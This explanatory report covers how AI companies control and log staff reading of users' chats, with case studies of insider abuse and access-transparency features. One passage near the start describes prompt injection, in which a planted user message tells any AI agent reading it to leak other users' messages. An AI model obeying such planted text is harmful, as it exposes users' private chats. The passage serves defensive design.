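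Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to search 3,000 chats, and it shows her 12 quotations, each from a different user. If the agent uses her account, the log shows that she opened all 3,000 chats. If it uses its own account, the log may not show who asked for the search. Each entry should therefore include the engineer's name, the agent's name and her grant number. The company also needs to record what the agent showed her, or an auditor can't tell which 12 users' words she read.

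An agent can also undo the limits on standing access. If all 160 engineers can question an agent that has permanent access to the whole store, any of them can learn what is in any chat. The agent should get no more access than the engineer's current grant allows, and lose it when the grant expires.

When an engineer uses an AI agent to read chats, the agent's working notes and its conversation with the engineer may contain text from those chats. Someone who later investigates a fault in the agent could read that text without opening the chat store, so the company should protect these records as it protects chats.

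Unlike a human reviewer, the agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text in the hope that an AI model will follow them. A user could, for instance, write a message telling any agent that reads it to include other users' messages in its report. Flagged chats may be especially likely to contain such attempts, because some come from people already trying to get past the model's safeguards. An agent that reads flagged chats should therefore have no access to unrelated chats and no means of sending text outside the company.

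### Attaullah Baig's lawsuit against Meta

Attaullah Baig, who worked on security at WhatsApp from 2021 to 2025, alleges that its owner, Meta, had almost no record of which engineers opened user data. He sued in September 2025, and CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation* describes his main claims. He says a security exercise found that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data, including sensitive personal information, and could move or steal it "without detection or audit trail". He also says that WhatsApp had no inventory of the data it collected and couldn't locate all of it.

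Baig claims that Meta punished him for raising these problems and then fired him. Meta denies this, saying it dismissed him for poor performance and his claims are distorted. It also says he was a software engineering manager, not WhatsApp's head of security. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration dismissed his retaliation complaint before he sued.

Baig does not allege that anyone stole user data, according to Hindustan Times' *Who is Attaullah Baig?* His case is separate from a lawsuit by users who claim that Meta staff could read WhatsApp messages. National Law Review reports that a court dismissed that complaint in 2026 but allowed the users to amend it.

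Baig's suit has survived in a narrower form. In March 2026 a magistrate judge dismissed it but let him try again (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit*, 2026). In September a judge allowed part of a later version to proceed (Berg, *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*, 2026). On 27 November a judge ruled that Meta and three executives must face the retaliation claim (Eslinger, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*, 2026). The judge found it plausible that they knew about or suspected his protected reports. The ruling decides only that the case can continue, so Baig's account of the engineers' access remains an allegation.

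Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former security chief, told the US Senate in 2022 that Twitter didn't know what data it had or where the data was, and so couldn't protect it. He linked this to employees having too much access.

### An inventory and a single way in

A data inventory lists every place where a company keeps chat text, who is responsible for it, who can open it, whether a log covers it and when it will be deleted. Without one, auditors can check only the logs they know about.

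Teams asked to list their copies will miss the ones nobody remembers making. The invented company could also put a unique string of random letters in each of its decoy chats and have software search its systems for those strings a week later. If one turned up in a debugging record missing from the inventory, the company would have found an unlisted copy without anyone reading a real user's chat.

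A few decoy messages are unlikely to leave a trace in a debugging record that keeps only 1 message in 1,000. With 1,000 decoys, the chance that at least one appears there is 63 percent, and with 3,000 it is 95 percent. Searching for decoys will also miss copies on a contractor's laptop and summaries in which an agent has reworded the text.

The next step is to have all staff and their tools read chats through a single service that checks each request, writes the log entry and only then releases the text. Debugging records and research datasets can then hold chat IDs instead of messages. An engineer who needs the messages behind an error, or an agent working for her, requests them from the service.

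Backups have to contain the chat text, but the company can encrypt them the same way it encrypts the chat store, with keys that only the service releases. Deleting a chat's key then makes every encrypted copy of that chat unreadable, including those in old backups, unless someone has kept a copy of the key.

Sending everything through one service slows down research on large datasets, and a fault in that service can stop all staff work on chats at once. Teams under pressure may then ask for exceptions, so each exception needs an entry in the inventory and an expiry date.

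The chatbot also needs readable text to answer a user, so the servers that run it hold messages in memory for at least a short time. An administrator who controls those servers could read the messages without sending the service a request.

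## What if insiders collude or administrators misuse their position?

An administrator who can read messages in a server's memory can bypass the approval process, and one who can change the access rules can grant themselves access. Separation of duties limits these administrators by dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. The person who asks to open a chat should not be able to approve the request, change the policy on who may ask, or control the log.

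### What two people can do together

Each of these separations fails when the right two people cooperate. Suppose an engineer at the invented company wants to read her ex-boyfriend's chats.

| Whose help she gets | What they do | What the records show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An approver | He approves a request based on an invented bug | Both names, on a request that looks normal |
| A policy administrator | He gives her a role that needs no approval and removes it ten minutes later | Two policy changes, if the company logs them |
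| A log administrator | He keeps her access out of the log | Nothing in the log, but perhaps a mismatch with the chat store |

An approver who colludes takes the smallest risk, because he can later claim that the requester fooled him too. The company can make it harder for a policy administrator to misuse the role by requiring a second person to approve each policy change and a day's delay before it takes effect. Outside witnesses can expose a log administrator who deletes an entry, but they can't expose one who keeps an entry from reaching the log. Detecting that requires the chat store to keep its own count of the chats it releases, under a different administrator.

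Someone who can change the approval software may not need an accomplice, since she could alter a few lines of code to approve all her own requests. Changes to that software therefore also need a second person's approval.

### How much random assignment helps

Suppose 20 people can approve the engineer's requests. Two of them would collude with her and the other 18 would refuse an improper request. If she can choose her approver, she succeeds every time. If software picks one at random, her chance is

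2/20 = 10 percent.

If it picks two different people and both have to agree, her chance is

2/20 × 1/19 = 1/190, or about 0.5 percent.

These figures assume that she asks only once, that she can't influence the draw, and that nobody senior tells the approvers to agree. The first assumption matters a lot because each new request gives her another draw.

| Approval needed | Success in one attempt | Success within ten attempts | Average refusals before success |
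| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One approver she chooses | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One random approver | 10% | 65% | 9 |
| Two random approvers | 0.5% | 5% | 189 |

If the log kept only approved requests, an auditor would see a valid approval but not the refusals before it. The company therefore has to log refusals too, and an approval that follows a refusal of the same request deserves a closer look. If the company suspended the requester after two refusals, her chance of approval would be 19 percent with one random approver and about 1 percent with two.

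The log should also include withdrawn and expired requests. Otherwise, a staff member could request access, wait to hear whether the request had been randomly assigned to a friend for approval, and withdraw it and try again if not. The software can also send repeated requests back to the same approvers, though the staff member may get around this by making up a different bug to justify access.

Careless approvers are a bigger problem than dishonest ones in this example. If the 18 honest approvers each approve a quarter of improper requests, her requests would succeed 32.5 percent of the time with one random approver. With two, they would succeed about 10 percent of the time, roughly 20 times the original figure. Even without colluders, two equally careless approvers would pass 6 percent of improper requests. The true figure could be higher, since each approver may assume that the other will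 check.

Assigning reviewers at random also makes it harder to trade favours, because an engineer who approves a friend's dubious request can't count on that friend to be the one reviewing hers.

### David Barksdale at Google

In September 2010, Google confirmed that it had dismissed an engineer, David Barksdale, for "breaking Google's strict internal privacy policies". It did not say what he had done, according to *Google fires engineer for violating privacy policies* (2010). The website Gawker alleged that Google had fired him in July for opening four teenagers' accounts without their consent.

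Barksdale was a site reliability engineer at Google, responsible for keeping its services running. The job gave him access to databases of emails and chat logs, according to CRN's *Google Engineer Fired In Teen Cyber-Stalking, Privacy Flap*. He allegedly looked through the call records, emails and chats of teenagers he had met through a technology group in the Seattle area. A former Google engineer told Gawker that people in this job had "unfettered access" to accounts on the services they oversaw, according to Silicon UK.

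If Gawker's account is right, limiting access to the data needed to investigate a real fault could have stopped the Google employee, because he had no fault to investigate in those four accounts. If he had invented one, a randomly chosen approver might have refused. Comparing the access log with bug reports could have exposed his visits. A conflict-of-interest check would probably have missed them, since Google had no obvious way of knowing that he had met the teenagers. None of these controls would have worked if his job let him reach the databases without going through them.

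Complaints from outside Google reportedly exposed the engineer months after the spying began. ITPro's *Google fires engineer for breaking privacy policy* mentions a suggestion that he opened the accounts to show off to friends and colleagues. If so, some of his colleagues may have known about the spying before the parents did.

Google said it carefully controlled how many employees had access to its systems. It also confirmed that this was the second time an employee had violated users' privacy, Fox News reported.

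### Saudi recruitment at Twitter

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's relations with influential users in the Middle East and North Africa. The court rulings in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026) describe how Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to the Saudi royal Mohammed bin Salman, cultivated him. When they met in London in December 2014, Binasaker gave Abouammo a watch worth about $42,000, although Twitter barred employees from accepting gifts worth more than $100. They also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption.

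About a week later, Abouammo looked up the account in Profile Viewer, an internal tool that let staff search for a user by name and see their email address, phone number and IP address (which can help locate a computer). He looked up the account again on six other days over the next ten weeks. In February 2015, he also looked up the email address behind an account that Twitter had suspended for impersonating a Saudi official. That month, Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had opened in his father's name, and sent two more payments of $100,000 after Abouammo left Twitter in May.

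Abouammo's job included handling impersonation complaints, so he had a legitimate reason to use Profile Viewer. A rule requiring an open case for each search would have blocked his searches for @mujtahidd, unless Binasaker had filed a complaint about the account. Hiding contact details would probably have been a better safeguard. Managers like Abouammo could only pass requests on to another team, so they may seldom have needed a user's phone number.

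The log was good evidence of what Abouammo had opened but not of what he had passed on. Investigators never recovered his WhatsApp messages with Binasaker, and the trial judge found no direct evidence that he had handed over the data. The jury had to infer that he had from circumstantial evidence such as the timing of the searches, Binasaker's emails and the money.

Ali Alzabarah, a site reliability engineer at Twitter, could see more user data than Abouammo, who introduced him to Binasaker. Alzabarah met Binasaker in Washington on 14 May 2015 and accessed the @mujtahidd account a week later. According to the criminal complaint, quoted by Brewminate, he accessed data on more than 6,000 users without authorisation between 21 May and 18 November. Saudi police had submitted emergency disclosure requests for at least 33 of those users.

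That is about 33 users a day for six months, so a daily cap might have stopped most of it. A more precise check would alert an auditor whenever someone outside the team handling government requests opens an account that a government has just asked about, since few other people need to. This check could have flagged Alzabarah 33 times, once for each of the 33 usernames.

Letting staff choose a colleague to approve their requests would have been a poor safeguard, because Abouammo and Alzabarah knew each other. If Alzabarah had been the only one of 20 approvers willing to help, choosing the approver at random would have given Abouammo a 5 percent chance of getting him. Requiring two approvers would have blocked the request, provided the other 19 refused improper requests.

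According to a 2018 New York Times article that the appeal court summarised, Twitter learned from a warning in late 2015 that Saudi operatives had groomed Alzabarah. The company questioned him that December. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* alleges that he asked for help to flee, left the country the next day and resigned by email on the way. A company that suspects a state is involved should therefore cut off the employee's access, copy the evidence and consider calling the police before it confronts anyone.

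### Charges and appeals

In 2019, US prosecutors charged Abouammo, Alzabarah and an alleged go-between, Ahmed Almutairi, with acting as unregistered agents of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors believed that Alzabarah and Almutairi were in Saudi Arabia, and only Abouammo has been tried before a US jury.

On 9 August 2022, that jury convicted Abouammo on six counts: acting as a foreign agent, conspiracy, fraud, two counts of money laundering, and falsifying a record. The falsified record was an invoice he created while FBI agents waited downstairs in his house. The jury acquitted him of five other fraud counts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000.

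In December 2024, a federal appeals court upheld Abouammo's convictions but threw out his sentence because the trial court had miscalculated the victims' losses (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case*, 2024). He left prison in June 2025.

On 11 June 2026, the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction for falsifying the invoice. He had created it in Seattle, so prosecutors should not have tried him for it in San Francisco. The ruling did not affect his other convictions, according to The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. The Court returned the case to the appeals court (*Ahmad Abouammo v. United States*, 2026).

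At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that her brother, a humanitarian worker, had been tortured in Saudi Arabia because of his satirical Twitter account and had since disappeared. Her testimony shows how exposure can harm a user, but the appeals court's summary doesn't specify who identified him, so the testimony doesn't link his capture to a particular search.

Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident whose data Alzabarah allegedly accessed, sued Twitter for negligence in 2019. A divided appeals court ruled that he sued too late, because he had "reason to discover" his claims by 2016 and California law gave him two years to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Hack Suit by Saudi Dissident Gets Thrown Out on Appeal* (2024).

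### Orders from above

Separation of duties assumes that the people involved can refuse one another. Suppose an executive at the invented company suspects a journalist of talking to an employee and tells an engineer to open the journalist's chats. If the engineer's manager approves the request on the executive's orders, the log names the engineer and the manager, although the executive made the decision alone. Choosing two approvers at random doesn't help if all 20 eligible approvers report to that executive.

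The request form should include the name of anyone who asked the engineer for the access. An engineer under pressure from an executive may be too frightened to name them, but having to omit the name at least makes the problem clear. The requirement also gives an honest engineer a reason to object.

The head of security needs independent supervision too. In *USA v. Sullivan*, McKeown (2025) upheld Joseph Sullivan's conviction for obstructing justice and concealing a felony, after he tried to cover up a major data breach while he was Uber's chief security officer. A security chief who controls the investigators and the log is also well placed to hide improper reading of users' data, though the case wasn't about that.

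A government can try to recruit or threaten several employees, but assigning approvers at random makes this much less effective. To have a better than even chance of getting one request approved, it would need to control 11 of the 20 approvers if the software draws one, and 15 if it draws two. Choosing approvers in different countries would make this even harder. Screening by nationality would be unfair and offer weak protection, since Abouammo was a US citizen.

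These odds no longer matter if a government pressures the company's leadership. Every approver works for the same employer, and the chief executive can replace them or change the rules. Only someone outside the company and beyond that government's reach has much chance of exposing this.

### Remedies and what they cost

The company could draw one approver from the engineer's own department, who can tell whether the bug makes sense, and one from a legal or privacy team with a different boss. Suppose each group has ten approvers, one of whom would collude. If approvers are picked at random, the engineer's chance of getting both colluders is 1 percent, up from about 0.5 percent if both approvers came from the combined pool of twenty. But no single department head can order both approvals. This seems worthwhile, because pressure from a boss is probably more common than a conspiracy between departments.

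Independent log custody means the people who keep the log don't report to anyone whose access it records. They could report to a committee of the board, and an outside firm could hold a full copy of the log. If an executive orders an engineer to read users' chats and the engineer obeys, this arrangement protects the record of that order. Whoever reads the log also needs the authority to question executives.

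Protected reporting channels can reveal misconduct that the log doesn't record, such as an unwritten order or a colleague boasting about what he has read. Staff need a way to report without going through their own manager. At Ring, a supervisor initially dismissed a co-worker's correct report. In the Coinbase case, customers' lawyers alleged that some managers took part in the theft; if that was true, reporting to those managers would have alerted people involved in it. Contractors also need access to the channel and protection from losing their assignment for using it. Peiter Zatko alleged that Twitter fired him for raising security problems, and an employee who expects the same treatment may well keep quiet.

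Outside auditors can compare approvals with refusals, look for policy changes that lasted only minutes, and submit improper requests to see who approves them, but they depend on what the company lets them see. Zatko alleged in his 2022 complaint, which the *Joint Appendix* summarises, that Twitter kept no log of who entered its live systems or what they did there. An auditor who examined only Profile Viewer's log would have missed any such access. Zatko also alleged that Twitter had failed to comply with a 2011 FTC order to maintain a security programme. Someone outside the company therefore needs to check the systems themselves as well as the company's description of them.

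Requiring more approvers adds delay. If each approver independently answers within an hour 80 percent of the time, a request that needs two will get both answers within an hour only 64 percent of the time. This is tolerable for the invented company's eight engineering requests a week, which would take 80 minutes of approvers' time in total at five minutes per approval. For its 60 daily account histories, two approvers would need a combined ten hours a day, and some decisions about threats of violence would have to wait.

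Each approver also learns something about the user, because an access request can reveal as much as a log entry. A request that contains only a random ID and a short technical reason reveals less, but it also keeps the approver from noticing, for example, that the account belongs to the engineer's ex-boyfriend. An automatic check for conflicts of interest can catch some of these cases.

The company should probably keep two approvers for searches by name, bulk exports and access outside the normal tools, where a single bad decision can do the most harm. An ordinary engineering grant for a few chats could need one randomly chosen approver. Account histories could open automatically under the case rule, with someone from outside the team checking a sample afterwards. In an emergency, a reviewer could use break-glass access at once, and two randomly chosen people could review that use the next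 day.

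## Can users and outsiders verify who read a chat?

Most of the checks described so far depend on people the company employs or pays. A user who wants to know whether anyone read her chat has to ask the company and trust its answer. Some providers now give business customers a record of each time staff open the customer's data, and European law gives individuals a right to part of this information.

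### Anthropic's record of human views

Anthropic offers some business customers a feature that reports when its staff view their prompts or Claude's replies. According to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, the internal tools that can access this content log a view event each time staff view it. Classifiers and other automated systems also process the content but don't create view events.

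Each event has a reason code from a closed list of four, and Anthropic promises to update the page if it adds another.

| Reason code | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| safety_review | Someone viewed the content in a usage-policy or safety investigation |
| incident_response | Someone viewed it while investigating an incident affecting the customer |
| policy_violation_investigation | Anthropic preserved it during an investigation of a policy violation |
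| csae_report | Anthropic preserved it as evidence for a child safety report |

The list has no code for legal demands, customer support or model training. Anthropic says its staff view customer content only under a published code, so if someone had to read a message to answer a court order, Anthropic would need to add a code or broaden an existing one. "Safety review" is also so broad that a customer can't tell from it whether the reviewer suspected a cyberattack or was checking a false alarm.

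The feature covers prompts and replies sent through Anthropic's main API, including those from its programming tool Claude Code when it uses an API key. It doesn't cover free or paid consumer plans or the Enterprise version of the Claude app, so people who use the app get no record of humans viewing their chats, even if their employer pays for it. It also excludes uploaded files, batches of requests, and Claude on Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's service.

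Eligible API customers have to apply for the feature. Anthropic says it isn't available to "platform deployments", meaning companies that serve Claude to their own users, but invites them to discuss their case. An event can include a label called a user profile. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), these companies have been able to use this label since 20 October to tell Anthropic which end customer a request came from. If Anthropic opened the feature to them, they could use the label to identify and notify the affected person.

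The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Access Transparency* had only the first two reason codes and no signed log. Anthropic also said then that it preserved content (kept it past the normal period for an investigation) only after a person had viewed it. On 10 July, Anthropic added the other two codes and explained that an automated safety system can also start preservation. It called this a clarification, so its practice may not have changed.

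The difference between preserving a message and reading it matters most to customers who encrypt their stored data with their own key. Anthropic re-encrypts preserved content outside that key, so software can take a message out of the customer's control before anyone has read it. The customer gets a separate event when this happens, but the event doesn't mean that a person has seen the message.

By November, Anthropic had added a signed, append-only log of events for each customer, still in beta. Customers can check it on their own computers with inclusion and consistency proofs. The log is not guaranteed to include events from before it was created.

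### One event, from the view to the customer's check

Anthropic's documentation includes a sample event from 8 June 2026. Its main fields are these:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Time of the view | 17:12:06 UTC |
| Time Anthropic recorded it | 17:12:09 UTC |
| Content | The ID of one message |
| Team | Safeguards |
| Employee | Always left blank |
| Reason code | safety_review |
| Position in the signed log | 41 |

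Suppose an insurer uses Claude to summarise claims. A member of Anthropic's Safeguards team opens one message on Monday afternoon, and Anthropic records the view three seconds later. That record can take up to two business days to reach the insurer, so it should arrive by Wednesday. If the view happens on a Friday, the insurer might wait until Tuesday.

The insurer's software collects the event through the service described in Anthropic's *Compliance API*, which gives organisations records of activity on their accounts. The feed has about 645 activity types, judging by the options in Anthropic's *Query compliance activities*, so the software has to filter for the right one. It also has to look back at least two business days each time it checks. If it requested only events recorded since its last check, it could miss one that Anthropic recorded on Monday but released on Wednesday.

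Next, the software looks up the message ID in the insurer's own records. This works only if the insurer saved the ID of every reply. Suppose the message is a summary of an arson claim that details how someone started the fire. A classifier could easily have mistaken that for a request for help with arson, so the reason code is plausible.

Finally, the software checks the proofs. The entry is at position 41, which makes it the 42nd in the log because positions start at zero. The inclusion proof doesn't cover one of the labels for the workspace, the part of the organisation that sent the message, so Anthropic could change that label without making the proof fail.

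The insurer now knows which message a reviewer opened and when, which team she was on and the general reason, but not how long she read, what she decided or whether she took a photograph. One logged event may also cover a lot of text, because applications often resend the earlier conversation with each new request.

Hiding the employee's name protects her from an angry customer, but it also hides patterns of access. If Safeguards opened 30 of the insurer's messages in a month, the insurer couldn't tell whether one person had opened them all or 30 people had opened one each. A permanent pseudonym for each employee, such as "Safeguards 17", would let the insurer tell the difference without learning who the employee is.

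### A view that creates no event

The position numbers help the insurer notice an event that Anthropic recorded but didn't deliver. If the feed contains positions 41 and 43 but 42 hasn't arrived after two business days, the insurer should ask for it. The insurer also has to collect preservation events, because they take up positions in the same log.

Now suppose that on Tuesday an engineer reads the arson summary through a debugging tool that isn't connected to the event system, so the log doesn't record the view. The next ordinary view takes position 42, the signature is valid and every proof passes. The insurer therefore has no evidence that the engineer read the summary.

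Anthropic says that an empty feed means no human at the company has viewed the customer's content. This is true only if every way of accessing the content creates an event in the feed. It also doesn't cover products outside the feature or views from the past two business days, which may not appear yet.

Customers with their own encryption keys have a second source of evidence, because their cloud provider logs each time Anthropic uses the key. But Anthropic stores keys briefly for reuse, so a person viewing a chat may not create a separate log entry. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* covers an option for customers to keep Claude's logs in their own cloud, which might let them record retrievals themselves.

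AI agents make it less clear what counts as a view. Anthropic describes its events as records of "manual views", which could exclude messages that an employee's agent searched and summarised. The customer would probably want at least an event for each message the agent quoted to the employee.

An outside auditor could test whether the tools record views by asking staff to open test messages through every tool that can display customer content, then checking that the customer receives an event for each one. If a tool failed to record 1 view in 50, a test of 50 views would miss the fault 36 percent of the time (0.98⁵⁰), and a test of 150 would miss it 5 percent of the time. The auditor would also need a complete inventory of the tools, because a forgotten debugging tool is the most likely to fail to record views.

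### Notice afterwards or permission before

Google records staff access for every Google Cloud organisation by default. According to Google's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, its logs give more detail about the employee than Anthropic's, including their job family, their employer, the country of their office and the country they were in at the time. In Google's sample, an engineer with an office in the United States opened the data from Canada. For countries with small populations, Google gives only the continent, presumably because naming the country could identify the employee.

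Google also has a code for legal demands and another for reviews of security, fraud, abuse or compliance. For support work, it gives the customer the case number, so the customer can check that the case exists. Google's *Access Transparency overview* also suggests checking that staff opened only the products and data the case was about. Google doesn't share internal ticket numbers for its own technical investigations, so the customer has little to check.

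Google's logs sometimes overstate what employees read. A "DATA_READ" entry means that an employee had permission to read customer data, not necessarily that they read it. This causes some false alarms, but it is safer than leaving out a possible view. Google also logs access by AI support agents, listing their job title as "Support Agent" and giving no location.

The logs still have gaps. In a 2025 copy of *Supported services*, Google warned that its staff might be able to view the text of queries in BigQuery, its data analysis service, without creating a log entry. Viewing the results does create an entry, but the query itself can also contain private information, for instance if it searches a clinic's records for a named patient's HIV test.

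Google Workspace, an email and office suite, has similar logs. Google's *Access Transparency* says they include support actions that a customer may have requested by phone.

Customers can't use these logs to block access. Google has a separate control for that, called Access Approval, through which it asks the customer before staff open the data. A customer can, for example, allow access only for support cases it has opened. Google puts the approval request's ID in the log entry, and Google's *Access Transparency Activity Events* lists a similar field for Workspace. The customer can then compare what it approved with what staff did. Microsoft also asks the customer first, through Customer Lockbox.

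| Control | When the customer finds out | Can the customer refuse? | An important gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Access Transparency | Up to two business days later | No | The Claude app and other products |
| Google's Access Transparency | After the access | No | Some BigQuery query text |
| Google's Access Approval | Before the access | Yes | Emergencies, which Google can log as "auto approved" |
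| Microsoft's Customer Lockbox | Before the access | Yes | Emergencies, legal demands and accidental views |

Asking customers for permission before reading their chats is the stronger control for support work. It doesn't suit abuse investigations, so notice afterwards is probably the most an AI company can offer for safety review. A log that arrives two days later can't protect a message that someone has already read, but it can discourage staff from misusing their access, because they know the customer will see it. It also gives the customer something specific to complain about.

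### What a SOC 2 report tests

Many software companies answer questions about staff access by offering a SOC 2 report. An independent accounting firm writes it, following standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its system and its controls, and the auditor judges them against criteria that always include security. The company can choose to add confidentiality, privacy, availability and the accuracy of processing.

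A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. A Type 2 report is much better evidence about staff access, because staff can stop following a well-designed approval process within months.

The auditor usually tests a sample. At eight a week, the invented company issues 416 engineering grants in a year. Suppose ten of them lacked a proper approval and the auditor examines 25. The chance that the sample contains none of the ten is

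(391/416) × (390/415) × … × (382/407) = 0.53, or 53 percent.

The auditor would then report no exceptions, even though the control failed ten times. If the sample included one of these failures, the auditor would normally describe it in the report but could still give a favourable overall opinion. A customer should therefore read the test results as well as the opinion.

The audit's scope matters as much as its sample. A company could meet the security criteria with role-based access and an annual access review, without limiting reviewers to the cases assigned to them. The system description might also leave out a contractor's system, in which case the auditor wouldn't test it. A report for the year to September doesn't cover a tool that engineers built that October.

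A user can't find out from a SOC 2 report whether anyone opened her chat, because even a thorough report covers the company's controls, not individual accesses. Companies usually give the full report only to customers and others who agree to keep it confidential, so a person on a consumer plan may never see one.

SOC 2 could, however, help with the debugging tool that is missing from the log. If a company listed "every tool that displays customer content creates an event" among its controls, the auditor would have to test it. The customer could then check the entries with proofs and rely on the auditor for some assurance that the tools create them. Few customers would think to ask for this specific control, but it would be more useful to them than another general statement about least privilege.

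### The Finnish bank employee

People on consumer plans in the EU have another way to find out who consulted their data. The GDPR lets them ask a company what personal data it holds and how it uses it. In case C-579/21, known as Pankki S after the bank involved, the EU Court of Justice decided on 22 June 2023 how far this right extends to staff access.

The man who brought the case was an employee and a customer of the bank. In 2014 he learned that other staff had consulted his customer data several times in November and December 2013. The bank later dismissed him. In May 2018, four days after the GDPR began to apply, he asked the bank who had looked at his data, exactly when, and why.

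The bank refused to name anyone, but it said its internal auditors had been checking whether he had a conflict of interest. Someone who owed money to one of his clients had the same surname, and the auditors wanted to find out whether he was that person. The bank said the check had cleared him. He complained to the Finnish data protection authority, which sided with the bank, and a Finnish court then referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

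The Court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the consultations, even though they took place before the GDPR applied, because he made his request after it began to apply. He had no general right to the names of employees who had acted under the bank's authority and on its instructions. A person can get those names only if they are essential for exercising their rights under the GDPR, and the company must also take the employees' rights into account. The same rules applied even though the company was a bank and the customer had worked there.

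A ChatGPT or Claude user in the EU can therefore ask when staff consulted her chats and for what purpose. The company normally has a month to answer, though it can sometimes take longer or withhold information, for instance where national law protects a criminal investigation. This right is broader than Anthropic's Access Transparency because it doesn't depend on which product she uses and she doesn't have to apply for it. But she gets only the company's statement, without proof. If she doubts the answer, she can complain to a data protection authority, which can demand the underlying records.

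The Court's distinction fits ordinary safety review well. A reviewer who reads an assigned chat is following instructions, and the user seldom needs the reviewer's name to challenge a ban. The main reason for withholding the name is weaker when an employee opens an ex-partner's chats without instructions to do so. But the user may need the name to find out which of these happened.

The Bravis hospital case shows why. From the log, the patient could recognise the secretary who had opened her file as her ex-husband's new partner, which a stranger auditing the hospital's files would have been unlikely to do. A log with dates but no names would still have shown 79 visits in four years, enough to justify a complaint. But if the secretary had looked only once, the date alone would have meant nothing to the patient.

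A company could let a user name a few people they fear, such as a former partner who works there, and have software check whether any of them opened the user's chats. The user would get a yes or no, and a yes would start an investigation. The company would need to limit the number of names, or someone banned for violent threats could submit lists of employees until he found the one who reviewed his chats.

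### Should a company tell users without being asked?

Few users will formally request details about who read their chat if they don't know anyone did. A company could instead notify every user whose chat a staff member opens. The novelist from the earlier example might find this note in her account settings: "On 3 March, a safety reviewer read seven messages in this chat and took no action."

If each of the 600,000 accesses a year at the invented company led to a notice and 1 in 100 notices prompted a question, the company would get 6,000 questions a year, or 24 per working day. At 15 minutes each, answering them would take six hours a day, less than one full-time job, so the workload is not a serious objection to sending notices.

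Investigations are a better reason for caution about notifying users immediately. Someone planning an attack who learns that a reviewer has read his chat may destroy evidence, move to another service or act sooner. Immediate notices would also help people trying to get past the safeguards. They could send 300 variations of a prompt, see which ones a person read, and avoid whatever those had in common. Access Transparency creates some of the same risk, and a delay of two business days would do little to stop someone patient. Anthropic's eligibility check probably offers more protection, because it can keep unknown customers from enabling the feature.

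A longer delay would solve most of this. The company could send the notice 30 days after the case closes, which for the novelist might mean early April. If an investigation were still open, staff could hold the notice back, but each hold should expire after 90 days unless someone outside the team renews it. Otherwise staff could use "under investigation" as a reason never to tell the user. If a court order forbids the notice, the company would have to wait until the order ends.

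Telling users that staff read their chats may harm some of them. A person who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts might feel exposed on learning that a stranger read the conversation, and might stop asking for help. An email notice could also alert a violent partner who reads the user's messages. A note in the account settings is safer, unless the partner can open the account. Users could choose in advance whether to receive notices, and the company could keep the record for users who later want to see it.

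Reviewers need protection too, because they ban people who make violent threats, and some of those people would try to find them. Even without a name, a team, a language and an exact time can identify a reviewer. If the invented company has two reviewers who read Icelandic and only one works at night, a notice that someone read an Icelandic chat at 3 a.m. identifies her to anyone who knows the schedule. The notice should give the date without the time and describe only the general type of work. The company can keep the full details for investigators and courts.

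These notices would be most useful when staff have no good reason to open a chat. If an engineer makes up a bug so she can read her ex-boyfriend's chats, he will get a notice that someone opened them to fix a technical problem. He knows that he never reported one and that she works there, which an auditor reading the same entry probably wouldn't know.

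## Can safety review work without staff reading chats?

If staff couldn't open users' chats, users wouldn't need a notice that staff had read them. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began offering some business customers an arrangement close to this. Software searches the customer's chats for misuse, and the AI company learns of a possible problem without seeing the text.

### The dispute over 30 days

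Zero data retention leaves staff with almost nothing to read, because the provider discards prompts and replies after processing them. But it also means safety software can judge only one request at a time. In March, Anthropic finished an internal report on how different retention rules could improve its safeguards. On 9 June, it began keeping all chats with its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks that become visible only across many requests.

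Many customers couldn't accept the data retention requirement, even though they accepted the reason for it. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, they would have had to change contracts and tell their own clients that another company was holding their data. Some handle privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, which only certain people may see. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the requirement would be unpopular and could lose the company business, but called it essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests.

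On 19 August, OpenAI announced a different approach, called Private Safety Processing. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI agreed that some risks show up only across several interactions, but said that software could look for them without giving its staff access. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in another conversation asks about remote access and what security tools can detect. Together, the questions might reveal a planned cyberattack.

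The next day, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote on X that his company had been developing a similar system with more than 100 customers, and that the two companies had reached "the same solution", The Stack reported. Anthropic announced its system on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers who use Anthropic's new system still have to keep their chats for 30 days, but in their own cloud storage. Both companies therefore accept that someone has to store the chats for a while.

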